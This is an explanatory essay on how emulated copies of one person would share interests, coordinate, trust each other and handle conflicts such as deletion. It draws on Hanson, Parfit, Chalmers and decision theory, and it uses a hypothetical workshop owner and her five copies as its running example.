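# How emulated copies of one person would coordinate, delegate and share judgement

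## Emulated copies and the idea of a council made of one person

A brain emulation is a program that would reproduce a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. No such program exists. If one did, whoever held the file could run it many times, and each copy would begin with the same memories, skills and habits. Since the 1990s, a small number of economists, philosophers and forum writers have asked how such copies would interact. One possibility is a council, a group of copies of one person that makes decisions jointly. Its members would start out agreeing about nearly everything, but how easily they could work together depends on several different things that the phrase "the same person" tends to conflate.

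### What an emulation is and what one could do with it

"Emulation" has a stricter sense than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation must also produce those outputs through the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the diarist's style and opinions fairly well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. The difference matters for any group of copies with a job to do, because they would keep facing situations that the diary, or any other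 record, doesn't cover.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), described how someone might build an emulated copy of a person. Researchers first learn to model small units of the brain, such as single cells or synapses (the junctions between neurons), well enough to predict how each unit's state changes with its inputs. They then take a real brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run the complete model on a computer. If the models of the units are good enough, the complete model should respond to the world as the original brain did. Nobody has to understand how the brain as a whole produces a thought, just as a programmer, in Hanson's comparison, can port software to a new machine without knowing how it works.

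As that comparison suggests, an operator could save an emulation by reading out the brain's current state and storing it, then start one or more running copies from that saved state. The operator could also pause a copy, restore one from a backup after an accident, or delete it. A reset ends a running copy and replaces it with a fresh one from a saved state. The original is the person, or the first saved state of that person. Branching is the moment when one mind becomes two or more that continue separately, and divergence is the build-up of differences in memory, skill, belief or values afterwards.

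A copy's speed can also be adjusted. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em* ("em" is his short word for an emulation), supposes that the cost of running a copy rises roughly in proportion to its speed, over a very wide range. A copy at a thousand times human speed would experience a year in just under nine hours. It would also cost about a thousand times as much per hour, so a year of thinking costs about the same at either speed. Running a copy very slowly is correspondingly cheap, so an operator can let a copy that has finished its task retire and run slowly instead of deleting it. Hanson also estimates that saving a copy's state costs so little that emulations could afford to do it every five minutes, as the copy experiences them.

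An operator probably couldn't edit the copies' minds. Hanson assumes that brains would remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them beyond a few tweaks. If so, nobody could transfer an afternoon's memories from one copy to another, or merge five copies back into one at the end of the week. Hanson does allow that emulations might read the surface of each other's minds by bringing matching brain areas into matching states. To share anything deeper, copies that have branched would have to tell each other, as colleagues do now.

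### How far the technology has got

Emulated copies of a person are still a remote prospect. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete wiring maps, at the level of single synapses, only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest mapped piece of human brain is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which people have fully checked 104 neurons out of about 16,000 cells. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once, spike by spike. In March 2026, Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reported a claim by the company Eon Systems that its emulated fly brain was driving a virtual body. That September, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reviewed later fly demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies", because a wiring map gives the number of connections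 between neurons but not their exact strength or delays. At human scale, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the team had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, and that the model covered about five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of normal speed. His optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years.

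### Who asked about copies working together

Hanson came to the subject through wages, in a 1994 essay that imagined emulations arriving before human-level artificial intelligence. His main example is an emulated contract lawyer who will agree to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. A few lawyers like her would be enough to push the wage down to the lowest that any of them would accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one woman. Hanson wrote only briefly about how such families of copies would get on. Some "might be very loyal, while others might fight constantly." Some might centralise the decision about how many more copies to make. A large family might do badly at creative work because its members think alike, but do well in trades where a standard worker with a known reputation is an advantage. He also asked which copies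 the law should punish when one commits a crime. The essay raises many of the questions discussed in later work, but it doesn't explain why a family would be loyal rather than quarrelsome.

In 2010 Carl Shulman wrote about "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* was more definite than his earlier writing. In it, all the copies of one human form a clan, whose members trust each other more than families or identical twins do today. Forum writers considered the question on a personal scale. In 2016 one who posted as DataPacRat asked how an uploaded person should organise copies of himself.

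Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote about copies in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), as part of a larger argument that this century may be the most important in history. He draws heavily on *The Age of Em*, though he finds the book overly specific, and he spends more time on what one person could do with copies of herself. She might copy herself hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem, then keep the most successful version. She might also have copies study a question in philosophy at high speed and summarise their findings for the original. Karnofsky also describes a community that resets itself to an earlier state whenever certain things change, such as who is in power. He calls this disturbing because it could keep a dictator in place for a very long time, but adds that the same mechanism could protect human rights.

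Nobody has observed two copies of a person together. Hanson reasons from standard economics, and Karnofsky largely from what people can already do with software. Both mostly consider very large populations of copies, but the difficulties are easier to see in a small firm.

### Ana's workshop

Ana runs a small workshop that makes and repairs furniture. She agrees to a brain scan. The methods that resolve single synapses work on dead tissue, so no biological Ana remains afterwards, and the saved state from the scan serves as the original. An operator starts five emulations from it on the same Monday morning. Each of them remembers locking up the workshop herself the week before.

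Karnofsky's companion piece, *Digital People FAQ*, points out that an emulated person could write emails, make video calls and do most office jobs from a simple virtual desk, and could learn to steer a robot. But the five Anas have no robots that can cut a dovetail, so they hire twenty people, none of them copies, to work at the benches, drive the van and deal with customers at the door. The Anas run at ordinary human speed to match their staff.

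In Hanson's example, the first lawyer keeps her house, her spouse and her job, and the copy starts from scratch, so it is obvious who gets what. In Ana's case, though, all five started from the same state at the same moment, and nothing in anyone's memory makes one of them the real owner. Suppose then that the law treats each as a person in her own right, as in the future the *Digital People FAQ* describes, and that they own the firm in equal shares.

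In the third month, a hotel offers the firm an order for four hundred chairs. The order would keep the workshop busy for a year, but the firm would have to borrow to buy the timber. Three Anas want to sign and two don't.

Perhaps the copies want different things. All five began that Monday caring whether the workshop survives and whether the joints are tight, and presumably they still do. But Ana also wanted things for herself, such as an occasional quiet week or the credit for landing a big customer, and "herself" now refers to a different individual in each copy.

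The copies might instead want the same things but have trouble trusting each other. Only one Ana has met the hotel's buyer, and she reports that he is reliable. The other four know how she judges people, because they do it the same way. They also know from their own experience how Ana talks when she badly wants a deal.

Even if they trust her completely, a three-to-two vote may be worth less than it looks. If Ana has always underestimated how long a large job takes, all five copies will underestimate it too, and counting their votes counts the same mistake several times. How much five copies can add to the judgement of one depends on what they have learned separately since the Monday they branched, and on whether they can share it.

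Someone still has to sign the hotel's order or refuse it. If one Ana signs while the others are still talking, the hotel will have what looks like the owner's signature and will expect its chairs. Shared values don't determine who may bind the group. Five people who all want the best for the firm can still deadlock, or commit it to two incompatible orders in one afternoon.

The twenty employees have a different problem. One Ana promises a joiner Fridays off, and another tells the joiner that this is out of the question. The joiner can't tell the two apart on a screen, and she has none of the shared memories that let the Anas guess what a colleague must have meant. The Anas' ability to get along with each other is weak evidence that they can manage strangers. They do have whatever skill Ana had at employing people unlike her, but five of them are now using it on the same staff at once.

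After years of work, the Ana who chases unpaid invoices may come to see every customer as someone who doesn't pay. If she votes against the next hotel for that reason, it is unclear whether the council has gained an expert or lost a member who still thinks as Ana did.

Philosophers disagree about whether the five copies are one person, and even if that were settled, the hotel would still need to know whose signature counts. The other questions also need separate answers, because copies with identical aims could share a blind spot, and copies who trust each other entirely could still manage other people badly.

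### What the example takes for granted

Any conclusion about the five copies depends on the example's assumption that emulation works and preserves character. Under that assumption, each copy at the start wants what Ana wanted, knows what she knew, and would react as she would have.

Emulated copies would bargain, vote and complain in the same way whether or not they were conscious. Karnofsky thinks a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious, but he argues that copies without consciousness would be just as productive and would still believe themselves conscious. Whether a copy is conscious does affect how bad it would be to delete it.

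The assumption that an emulation preserves a person's character is much stronger than the assumption that someone will one day run a human brain on a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues leave the preservation of personality out of their survey. Schons expects the first human models to be generic, because their builders will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains to get enough of it. An operator could also run five copies of a generic brain, but there would be no original person, like Ana, whose judgement they were supposed to preserve.

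An emulation could also have a fault that would be hard to spot on the first day. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a forum memo that draws on the same survey, separates the rules by which neurons signal to each other over milliseconds from the rules by which connections change as a person learns. It judges the signalling rules probably tractable and the learning rules the critical uncertainty, because the imaging methods that resolve single synapses destroy the tissue, so each synapse can be observed only once. Most existing models leave learning out. The memo suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would be recognisably the same person at first, but that its learning, emotional regulation and personality would then change much as they do in someone under long-term drug use. The argument is an analogy with the effects of antidepressants,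 sedatives and lost sleep, so it gives a reason to worry but no estimate of how fast the change would come. If the learning rules were wrong, all five copies at Ana's firm would share the fault. They might well change in the same direction, and comparing notes would then reassure them. An old customer who knew Ana before the scan would be better placed to notice.

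## What copies of one person share and what they do not

The five Anas start out exactly alike, but this does not show that they are one person with one set of interests. Being the same person, having the same character and values, and having the same interests are separate matters, and even in ordinary life one can hold without the others. Ana at fifty is the same person as Ana at six, though she has kept hardly any of her tastes or beliefs. Two strangers who own shares in the same company both gain when the share price rises, whatever else they disagree about.

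Two people could also have exactly the same character without being the same person. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a twin who duplicates him down to the last molecule and so thinks and feels just as he does. Chalmers would still survive the twin's death, and if he were killed himself, the twin's survival would be at best a consolation.

The Anas are more closely tied to Ana than that twin is to Chalmers. They remember locking up the workshop because Ana locked it up, and the scan passed the memory on to them. Many philosophers think this kind of link is what makes someone the same person from one year to the next.

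### Whether the copies are one person

The best-known account of the link is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which starts from direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or acting on an intention formed the day before. When enough of these hold between a person at two times, the two are strongly connected. Ana at fifty may have few such connections to Ana at six, but each year of her life is strongly connected to the next, and this overlapping chain gives her what Parfit calls psychological continuity. He calls connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause "Relation R", and holds that it is what matters in survival, even where identity is missing. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, quotes these definitions and thinks many people who have considered the question agree with Parfit.

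Branching is the reason to separate survival from identity. If Ana were identical to both copy one and copy two, the copies would be identical to each other. But by Tuesday, copy one is on the phone to a timber merchant while copy two does the accounts, and neither knows what the other is thinking, so they are plainly two individuals. Ana therefore can't be identical to both, and neither copy has a better claim to be her.

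Chalmers considers a case in which the scan leaves Dave's brain unharmed. Afterwards, BioDave has the old brain and DigiDave runs on a computer. Most people would let BioDave keep Dave's house and friends, which suggests that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is someone new. But if DigiDave is someone new while the old brain is alive, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn him into Dave.

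Closest-continuer theorists hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him, so DigiDave becomes Dave when BioDave dies. A drawback is that whether DigiDave is Dave then depends on what happens to somebody else. The theory also can't settle which of the five Anas is Ana, since all are equally closely related to the original. Chalmers thinks that anyone who hopes to survive an upload does better to follow Parfit, on whose view Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either. Chalmers admits that this raises awkward questions about who then has Dave's rights. Ana's case is easier in that respect, because no biological Ana remains to claim the workshop.

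Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person could survive a scan that destroys the brain, but he has no settled view and would hesitate before undergoing one. In support of survival, he describes a case in which surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits each month for a hundred months. It is hard to name the month in which Dave dies, and hard to see why making the same replacement in a few seconds would kill him.

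Defenders of psychological branching identity go further than Parfit and say one person's consciousness can continue in several places at once. They start from people who have lost half of the brain to disease or surgery and who seem to carry on as themselves, whichever half is gone. Surgeons also sometimes treat epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves. Either half could have continued the patient alone, so on this view both do. The proposed rule is that a later mind continues an earlier one if it contains at least half of the earlier mind's psychological structure, and all five Anas easily pass that test. The evidence is uncertain, because philosophers haven't agreed on what happens to the person in a divided brain. The careful form of the theory also covers only copies taken at a single instant, and its defenders leave open whether two copies made a minute apart would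 share an identity.

Parfit's account and the branching account both describe how Ana is linked to each copy, but they imply much less about how the copies are linked to each other. The copies are connected only through their shared past as Ana. Copy one will never remember what copy two experienced on Tuesday, and nothing copy two intends that day will lead directly to an action by copy one.

Philosophers are divided even about cases with a single copy. The usual test is the teletransporter, a machine that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. *Who Are You?* (Carroll 2009) reports that when the 2009 PhilPapers survey put this case to professional philosophers, 337 of the 931 respondents (36.1 per cent) accepted or leaned towards survival and 31.1 per cent towards death. In the 2020 survey, 35.2 per cent chose survival and 40.1 per cent death. That may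 not be a real shift, since the second survey questioned a wider group and left out people who skipped the question or didn't know the case. The 2020 survey also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, and respondents favoured death by a wider margin, 54.2 per cent to 27.5 per cent.

Shulman takes the 2009 result as a sign that people are willing to adopt generous accounts of survival, but notes that the question covers an individual's descendants and not her "copy-siblings". The later answers about emulation make that willingness look weaker. But they may not be a good guide to people like Ana, because someone who volunteers for a scan that destroys her brain presumably either expects to survive it or doesn't much mind if she doesn't.

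### How identical minds come to have opposed interests

The five Anas can disagree with each other even if they never settle whether they are one person.

1. At the moment of branching, the copies have exactly the same preferences.
2. Some of those preferences are self-regarding, which means that they are about what happens to the person who has them.
3. After branching, "me" in each copy's thoughts picks out a different individual.
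4. So an outcome can give one copy what she wants and deny it to another, even though both would describe what they want in the same words.

A commenter on the forum post *Where do selfish values come from?* explains the third premise by comparing it to a number in a computer's memory that marks a position in a file. If someone moves the number to another computer with different files, the same number will point to different data.

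Suppose a museum asks Ana's firm to design a single chair. The work will take a month, and meanwhile somebody has to chase unpaid invoices. All five Anas agree that both jobs need doing, and they are equally good at both, so the firm does just as well whoever gets which. But each of them would enjoy designing the chair and hate chasing invoices. Their likeness helps them agree about the firm, but it also makes them all want the same job. In a group of five strangers, one might have enjoyed chasing invoices.

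Deletion is a harsher case. Suppose the firm can afford to keep only four copies and can't pay to run the fifth slowly in retirement. The Anas may agree that the workshop should continue and that one of them must therefore be deleted. They may also agree to draw lots. But if copy three is picked, she has a reason the others lack to want a second draw.

This argument assumes that each copy's self-concern extends only to that copy, which needs explaining. Wei Dai, who wrote the post on selfish values, approaches this by asking how someone could design a selfish artificial agent. One such agent cares only about what it perceives. A second contains a fixed, detailed description of itself and cares about whoever fits it. A third starts out caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

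Copying affects these designs differently. If Ana were the second kind of agent, all five copies would fit the same description, so each would care about all of them and they would have nothing to fight over. If she were the third kind, the copies would care about each other until the first observation that told them apart, perhaps a different number in the corner of each screen. If she cared only about her own perceptions, the copies would compete as soon as their experiences differed. Dai says people do not begin as the second kind, because nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain, but he allows that people might have turned themselves into such agents later. One commenter gives a simpler explanation, that each person is wired into only her own nervous system and so feels only her own pleasures and pains. The same would be true of each copy of Ana.

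A reply under the same post gives an example in which a person is copied, and one of the two copies then chooses between one unit of pleasure for herself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, even a thoroughly selfish person would want the chooser to give the other copy two units, because both copies will be her future selves. After the copying, the chooser is just as selfish, and she takes the one unit for herself. If both copies face this choice, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by taking the one unit, whatever the other does, so both end up with one when they could have had two.

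### Whether the copies could avoid the conflict

A copy might reject the third premise and count all the others as herself. If she thinks what matters is that someone psychologically like her survives, losing one copy may not trouble her much. Shulman, borrowing a comparison from Hanson's 1994 essay, suggests that deleting an emulation and replacing it with a copy made the night before might be no worse than waking up with no memory of a night's drinking. The comparison is less comforting the longer ago the copies branched. Copy three would lose only a morning's memories if the Anas deleted her at noon on the first Monday, but she would lose everything she had learned since that Monday if they deleted her in the third month.

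A wide view of survival is less help in deciding who designs the chair. Copy two may believe that she lives on in copy four, but she will still spend the month on the invoices and feel none of copy four's pleasure in the design.

The argument for a wide view may also support a different conclusion. *You Survive Teletransportation*, a philosophy paper, argues that there is no relevant difference between being teletransported and surviving from one day to the next. It adds that this argument may show that people have little reason, for their own sake, to care about surviving at all. A copy persuaded by this would mind deletion less because she had less to lose than she had thought, which is different from believing that she would survive through the other Anas.

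A person's beliefs about survival also may not determine how she would feel when faced with a copy. In one forum discussion, a participant believed that his copy would continue his consciousness as well as he himself would after forgetting the past few days, but he admitted that he had trouble feeling that this was true. Another called his copy a separate person whom he would help for the same reasons he would help a close friend.

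A separate forum poll asked readers how long they would dig a trench with a pickaxe to have an extra copy of themselves living an identical life in a world they could never contact. Some wouldn't have dug for even a day, because they placed no value on a life they could never affect. One respondent compared the copy's value to that of a child who outlives its parent. Another wanted at least eleven copies, but only if they could talk to each other and take up different work, and he was confident that their main goals would stay compatible. The respondents chose to take part and were answering a hypothetical question, so the poll can't show how copies would behave. It does suggest that originals would differ a good deal in how they regarded their copies, and that nobody should infer Ana's attitude from her agreement to the scan.

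Copies could also accept their own deaths if they cared mostly about things other than themselves. Shulman suggests that a soldier who is willing to die for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times, provided that other copies were there to take up her projects and commitments. Likewise, someone who judges actions only by their results might approve of replacing herself with a copy who would do more good. Neither needs a special theory of identity, because each can regard herself as a separate individual who will really die and accept it for the sake of something that matters more to her.

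This works for people who have such values, and Shulman expects that the people best suited to emulation would combine useful skills with some mixture of these values and generous views of survival. Whether it works for Ana is less clear. She cares about the workshop and might give up a lot to save it. But a soldier's sacrifice is for an emergency, and most of what the Anas have to divide doesn't involve one. The workshop will survive whoever gets the chair. When either choice serves the shared aim equally well, that aim gives copy two no reason to prefer the invoices, and how she feels about them depends on her own preferences.

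Shulman's reply starts from self-concern. Suppose A is about to be copied and cares only about her future selves, B and C, and about both equally. If B and C each care only about themselves, B will refuse to give up one unit of pleasure so that C can have two, and A will see each such refusal as a net loss of one unit. A's wishes are therefore likely to be best satisfied if B and C care about each other as much as about themselves, so she has a selfish reason to make them do so.

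The argument shows what A should want before the copying, but not that B will want it too. A cares about her own descendants, so B, who inherits that preference, will care about B's own descendants, who don't include C. A therefore has to change herself before the branching or change the copies afterwards. Shulman imagines doing this by putting thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of education, testing them, building the next generation from the ones who did best, and deleting the rest. Most originals could hardly do that, and the many deletions it requires raise ethical problems of their own.

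Forum writers have made a more modest suggestion, that a copy who has just woken up and doesn't yet know much about her own situation could sign a contract that takes all her savings if she later fails to treat the other signatories unselfishly. Someone objected that people could already sign such contracts and would gain from them if they worked, yet all they have are approximations such as insurance and marriage. Another participant replied that copies would have more in common than any two people do now. Ana did none of this. She was an ordinary furniture maker when she was scanned, so nobody has prepared the five copies for whatever they feel for each other on Monday.

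Copies who began by caring equally about each other might later stop. One forum writer expected to start out fairly altruistic towards his copies and to approve of helping them whenever their benefit was greater than his loss. But each time he helped, he would remember the loss, while the other copy would remember the benefit. He expected to learn from this experience to stop helping, even if the policy was sound overall.

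When copies divide up work, each remembers only its own share. If one woman does her invoices on Monday so that she can spend Friday on a design she loves, she remembers both days, and the good one helps to reward her for the bad one. If copy two does the invoices so that copy four can design the chair, copy two remembers a dull month and has no memory of the lovely one that copy four spent designing. The forum writer thought that he and his copies could cooperate for mutual benefit for quite a long time. But he expected to lose, perhaps fairly quickly, the willingness to help them for nothing in return, beyond what he would do for a close friend.

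This is one person's guess about himself, but the mechanism is believable. It is probably less one-sided than he suggests, because people also enjoy seeing others happy. Parents remember many of the sacrifices they have made for their children and keep making them. A commenter under *Where do selfish values come from?* suggests that children learn concern for others by catching their feelings, and that most people end up somewhat selfish because they catch those feelings only in part. If a copy could have one unit for herself or give two to another copy, she would have to feel at least half of the other's pleasure to be as well off giving. Copy two might feel that much if copy four showed her the finished chair and was obviously delighted, but probably not if they worked on separate schedules and hardly spoke.

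The Anas could also take turns. Each would then remember both dull and delightful months, and would learn from experience that she benefits from the arrangement. But she would be learning to trade with the others, and that gives her no reason to make a sacrifice for a copy who can't do anything for her in return. If copy three accepts the result of the draw, she can't expect a turn later.

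## Whether copies would cooperate with and trust one another

The Anas could settle most of their quarrels over chairs and invoices if each could count on the others to give something up when their turn came. When each is tempted to take without giving, they face the prisoner's dilemma again. Whether copies could cooperate anyway depends partly on how they reason about each other.

### One game between two copies

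Suppose copy two and copy four play a game once, in separate rooms and unable to talk. Each chooses to cooperate or defect, and the prizes are days of holiday.

| | Copy four cooperates | Copy four defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy two cooperates** | 3 days each | copy two gets 0, copy four gets 5 |
| **Copy two defects** | copy two gets 5, copy four gets 0 | 1 day each |

This is a dilemma only if each copy cares mainly about her own holiday. If copy two valued each of copy four's days at more than two-thirds of one of her own, she would cooperate whatever she expected copy four to do. But each copy keeps Ana's self-regarding preferences, and Ana may not care that much about a copy. People who aren't selfish can also face such a dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that members of a group who each rationally pursue their goals, whatever those are,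 may achieve less than if they had not. For instance, copy two might want to spend the firm's money on apprentices, and copy four on better machines.

A causal decision theorist picks the act with the best effects. Copy two can't affect copy four's choice, so she treats it as fixed and assigns some probability *q* to copy four cooperating. Cooperating then earns her 3*q* days on average, while defecting earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Defecting is better by 1 + *q* days, whatever *q* is. Copy four reasons the same way, so both defect and get one day each instead of the three they would have got if both had cooperated.

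An evidential decision theorist picks the act she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. Copy four thinks exactly as copy two does, so copy two's cooperation is excellent evidence that copy four is cooperating too. If their choices are certain to match, copy two compares three days with one and cooperates.

David Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a player may take a thousand dollars from an open box, and a closed box beside it holds a million only if a reliable predictor expected her to leave the thousand. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other prisoner takes the place of the predictor. Lewis thought the best way to predict someone would be to make a replica of her, put it in a replica of her situation, and watch what it did, and copies of Ana would be replicas of this kind.

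The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave a different argument for cooperating in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He compared the players to two schoolchildren in different states dividing 507 by 13. Neither influences the other, but both will get 39 if they do it correctly. Likewise, if the dilemma has a rational answer, every rational player must reach the same one, so the only outcomes left to compare are everybody cooperating and everybody defecting. Hofstadter called people who reason this way, and rely on each other to do so, superrational.

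Hofstadter tested the idea by post on twenty friends. Each made a single choice that counted against all nineteen others, with the payoffs in the table paid in dollars. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have got $57. Most of the cooperators had other reasons for their choice. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to print that he had defected. The friends were bright and knew that the others were too, but they weren't copies. One of them, Sidney Nagel, wanted to cooperate but defected because he thought his choice wouldn't affect anybody else's.

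Functional decision theory is an attempt to explain exactly why an agent should take her copy's choice into account. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe an agent who treats her decision as the output of a calculation and asks which output would have the best results. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Copy two and copy four are likewise running the same calculation, so if copy two supposes that she defects, she must suppose that copy four does too. She prefers the outcome in which both cooperate, so she cooperates.

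Functional and evidential reasoners both cooperate here, but they may act differently when copies have other things in common. Suppose a flaw in the scan gives some emulations both a love of loud music and a risk of sudden breakdown. An evidential reasoner might give up loud music because playing it would be evidence that she has the flaw, even though giving it up wouldn't reduce her risk. (Some evidential theorists reply that she has already noticed how much she loves the music, so she would learn nothing new by playing it.) A functional reasoner cooperates with copy four because copy four's choice depends on how she reasons, but she plays the music because the flaw doesn't.

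The theory requires copy two to work out what would follow if a fixed calculation had a different result, which is a little like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which restates the theory in the notation statisticians use for cause and effect, also concludes that something like a formal theory of logical causality would be needed.

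### What the causal theorist replies

Lewis accepted that like-minded players will probably make the same choice, but he would still have defected against a perfect replica. Suppose both copies defect and copy two gets one day. If she had cooperated, copy four would still have defected, and copy two would have got no days. A causal theorist needs to claim only that copy two is a day better off than if she had cooperated, not that she could actually have defected while copy four cooperated.

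The philosopher John Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had failed to see the force of his own points. Leslie imagined an exact double of himself in the other half of the universe. If Leslie throws a stone, the double throws one too, so if Leslie wants a bird killed over there, he need only throw his own stone in the right way. He called this "quasi-causing" and considered it as good as real causing for getting things done. A causal theorist can agree that the bird will die and still deny that Leslie's throw affected it.

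The disagreement is about what copy two should hold fixed when she imagines choosing differently. Lewis held fixed everything her act doesn't cause, while Yudkowsky and Soares hold fixed only what doesn't depend on her reasoning. They argue that a causal reasoner who knew beforehand that she would face Newcomb's problem would gladly bind herself to leave the thousand dollars, and they think the right theory of rational choice wouldn't advise people to avoid following it. Some causal theorists accept this result and say it can be rational to bind oneself to do something that will later be irrational.

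For Ana, the argument matters less than it may seem. Under any of these theories, she should bind her future copies to cooperate before the scan, because a binding promise made then would cause both of them to do so. The theories conflict only once the copies are separated without a binding agreement. Even then, they cover only what copy two should do. She will actually do whatever Ana, who had probably never heard of these theories, would have done.

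### Copies that match only some of the time

Copies of Ana would match perfectly only if their experiences since branching were identical. Suppose instead that copy two thinks there is a probability *p* that copy four will make the same choice as she does, whichever choice that is.

1. If copy two cooperates, she gets 3 days when they match and 0 when they don't, which averages 3*p*.
2. If she defects, she gets 1 day when they match and 5 when they don't, which averages *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*.
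3. An evidential reasoner therefore cooperates when 3*p* is greater than 5 − 4*p*, which means when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats imperfect likeness the same way, with an example in which the players' decisions match 80 per cent of the time. At that rate, with Ana's payoffs, cooperating is worth 2.4 days and defecting 1.8.

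The threshold depends on the stakes. It equals the gap between the payoffs for cheating and being cheated (here 5), divided by the sum of that gap and the gap between the payoffs for joint cooperation and joint defection (here 2). Lewis used prizes of a thousand and a million dollars, which put the threshold at 50.05 per cent, so even a very poor replica was enough to raise his puzzle. Copies that could share a large gain by each giving up a little would need to be only slightly alike. They would need to match almost every time if the gain were small and being cheated meant a large loss.

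An evidential reasoner needs to know how much more likely the other copy is to cooperate if she does. A long record of agreement doesn't establish this, so the rate at which two copies usually agree shouldn't be read as *p*. Suppose each Ana cooperates nine times in ten, and the tenth time depends on something private, such as how badly she slept. Two of them will then match 82 per cent of the time, well above 5/7. But copy two can't infer anything about copy four's choice from her own, because copy four cooperates nine times in ten either way. Cooperating is therefore worth 2.7 days to copy two, and defecting 4.6.

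Experience since the Monday they branched weakens the connection further. If copy two has spent a month on invoices and copy four has spent it designing a chair, copy two may feel that she is owed a holiday. They still reason the same way, but from different facts, so they can reach different answers. A commenter on the forum post *Should you cooperate with your almost identical twin in the prisoner's dilemma?* suggests that this won't matter when the choice is clear. He would cooperate if he strongly preferred joint cooperation to every other outcome, because someone slightly different from him would probably still make the same choice. If he found the choice close, a small difference could lead the other player to choose differently.

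When the copies have different roles, they may not face matching choices. Copy three, who lost the draw for deletion, has to decide whether to accept the result, and none of the others faces that decision. Her position is more like that of the stranded man in an example of Parfit's, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to test their theory. A driver will take him out of the desert only if she believes he will pay her a thousand dollars once they reach the city, and she is very good at detecting lies. Causal and evidential reasoners would see nothing to gain by paying once they were safe, so the driver can tell that they won't pay and leaves them behind. A functional reasoner would pay, and so gets the ride. Similarly, if the other Anas could foresee that a loser would refuse to be deleted, they wouldn't agree to a draw. But copy three would have to give up her life rather than a thousand dollars.

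### Trust as two beliefs

Copy two trusts copy four with the firm's money if she believes both that copy four means well by her and the firm and that she can predict what copy four will do with it. She needs the second belief because a well-meaning partner may be careless. But prediction isn't enough without goodwill, as one of Hofstadter's friends shows. Scott Buresh noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and concluded that six or seven of the twenty players would cooperate. Six did, so his prediction was almost perfect, but he himself defected.

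Copies of one person would tend to give the same answers, though this may not guarantee that they could predict one another. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* tested pairs of children aged 7 to 13, who answered questions separately, both for themselves and while trying to match the other child's answers without discussion. The 53 pairs of identical twins agreed more overall than the 85 fraternal pairs or the 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age. Some of that agreement may come from shared taste, but copies who only want to pick the same meeting place can rely on it.

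Copy two could correctly expect copy four to act as she would, but be wrong about what she herself would do. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), asked students whether they would buy a flower in a coming charity sale. More than four in five said they would, but fewer than half did. The students also overestimated how many of their classmates would buy one, but by less. In later experiments in the paper, people used information about how others usually behave to predict what a stranger would do, but largely ignored it when predicting what they would do themselves.

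This is a problem for a copy who predicts her colleagues by asking herself what she would do. If Ana overrates her own generosity, copy two will expect more from copy four than she gets, and will wrongly conclude that copy four has changed. She would make better predictions by treating copy four as a stranger with a track record, and counting how often Ana returned calls she had promised to return. Together, the five copies would soon have a much longer record to use than any one person has.

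People also break agreements with themselves. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about the person who puts her alarm clock across the room at night because she doesn't trust her morning self to get up. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), traced such failures to the way a reward grows more attractive as it comes closer. On Monday, a person may prefer to spend Friday afternoon finishing the accounts, but by Friday lunchtime she would rather take the afternoon off. Her preference changes even though she has learned nothing new, shares the memories and character of the self who made the plan, and has every reason to wish that self well.

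If Ana often breaks resolutions like this, copy two shouldn't take copy four's Monday promise as a forecast of Friday. But copy two can hold copy four to the promise in a way that Monday's Ana can't hold her later self to a resolution, because copy two will still be there on Friday afternoon to ask where the accounts are. Ainslie thought that people keep resolutions partly by treating each lapse as a sign of how they will behave in future, so that one idle Friday puts all the others at risk. Copies could reason the same way about each other, with copy two taking a lapse by copy four as evidence about all five of them, including herself.

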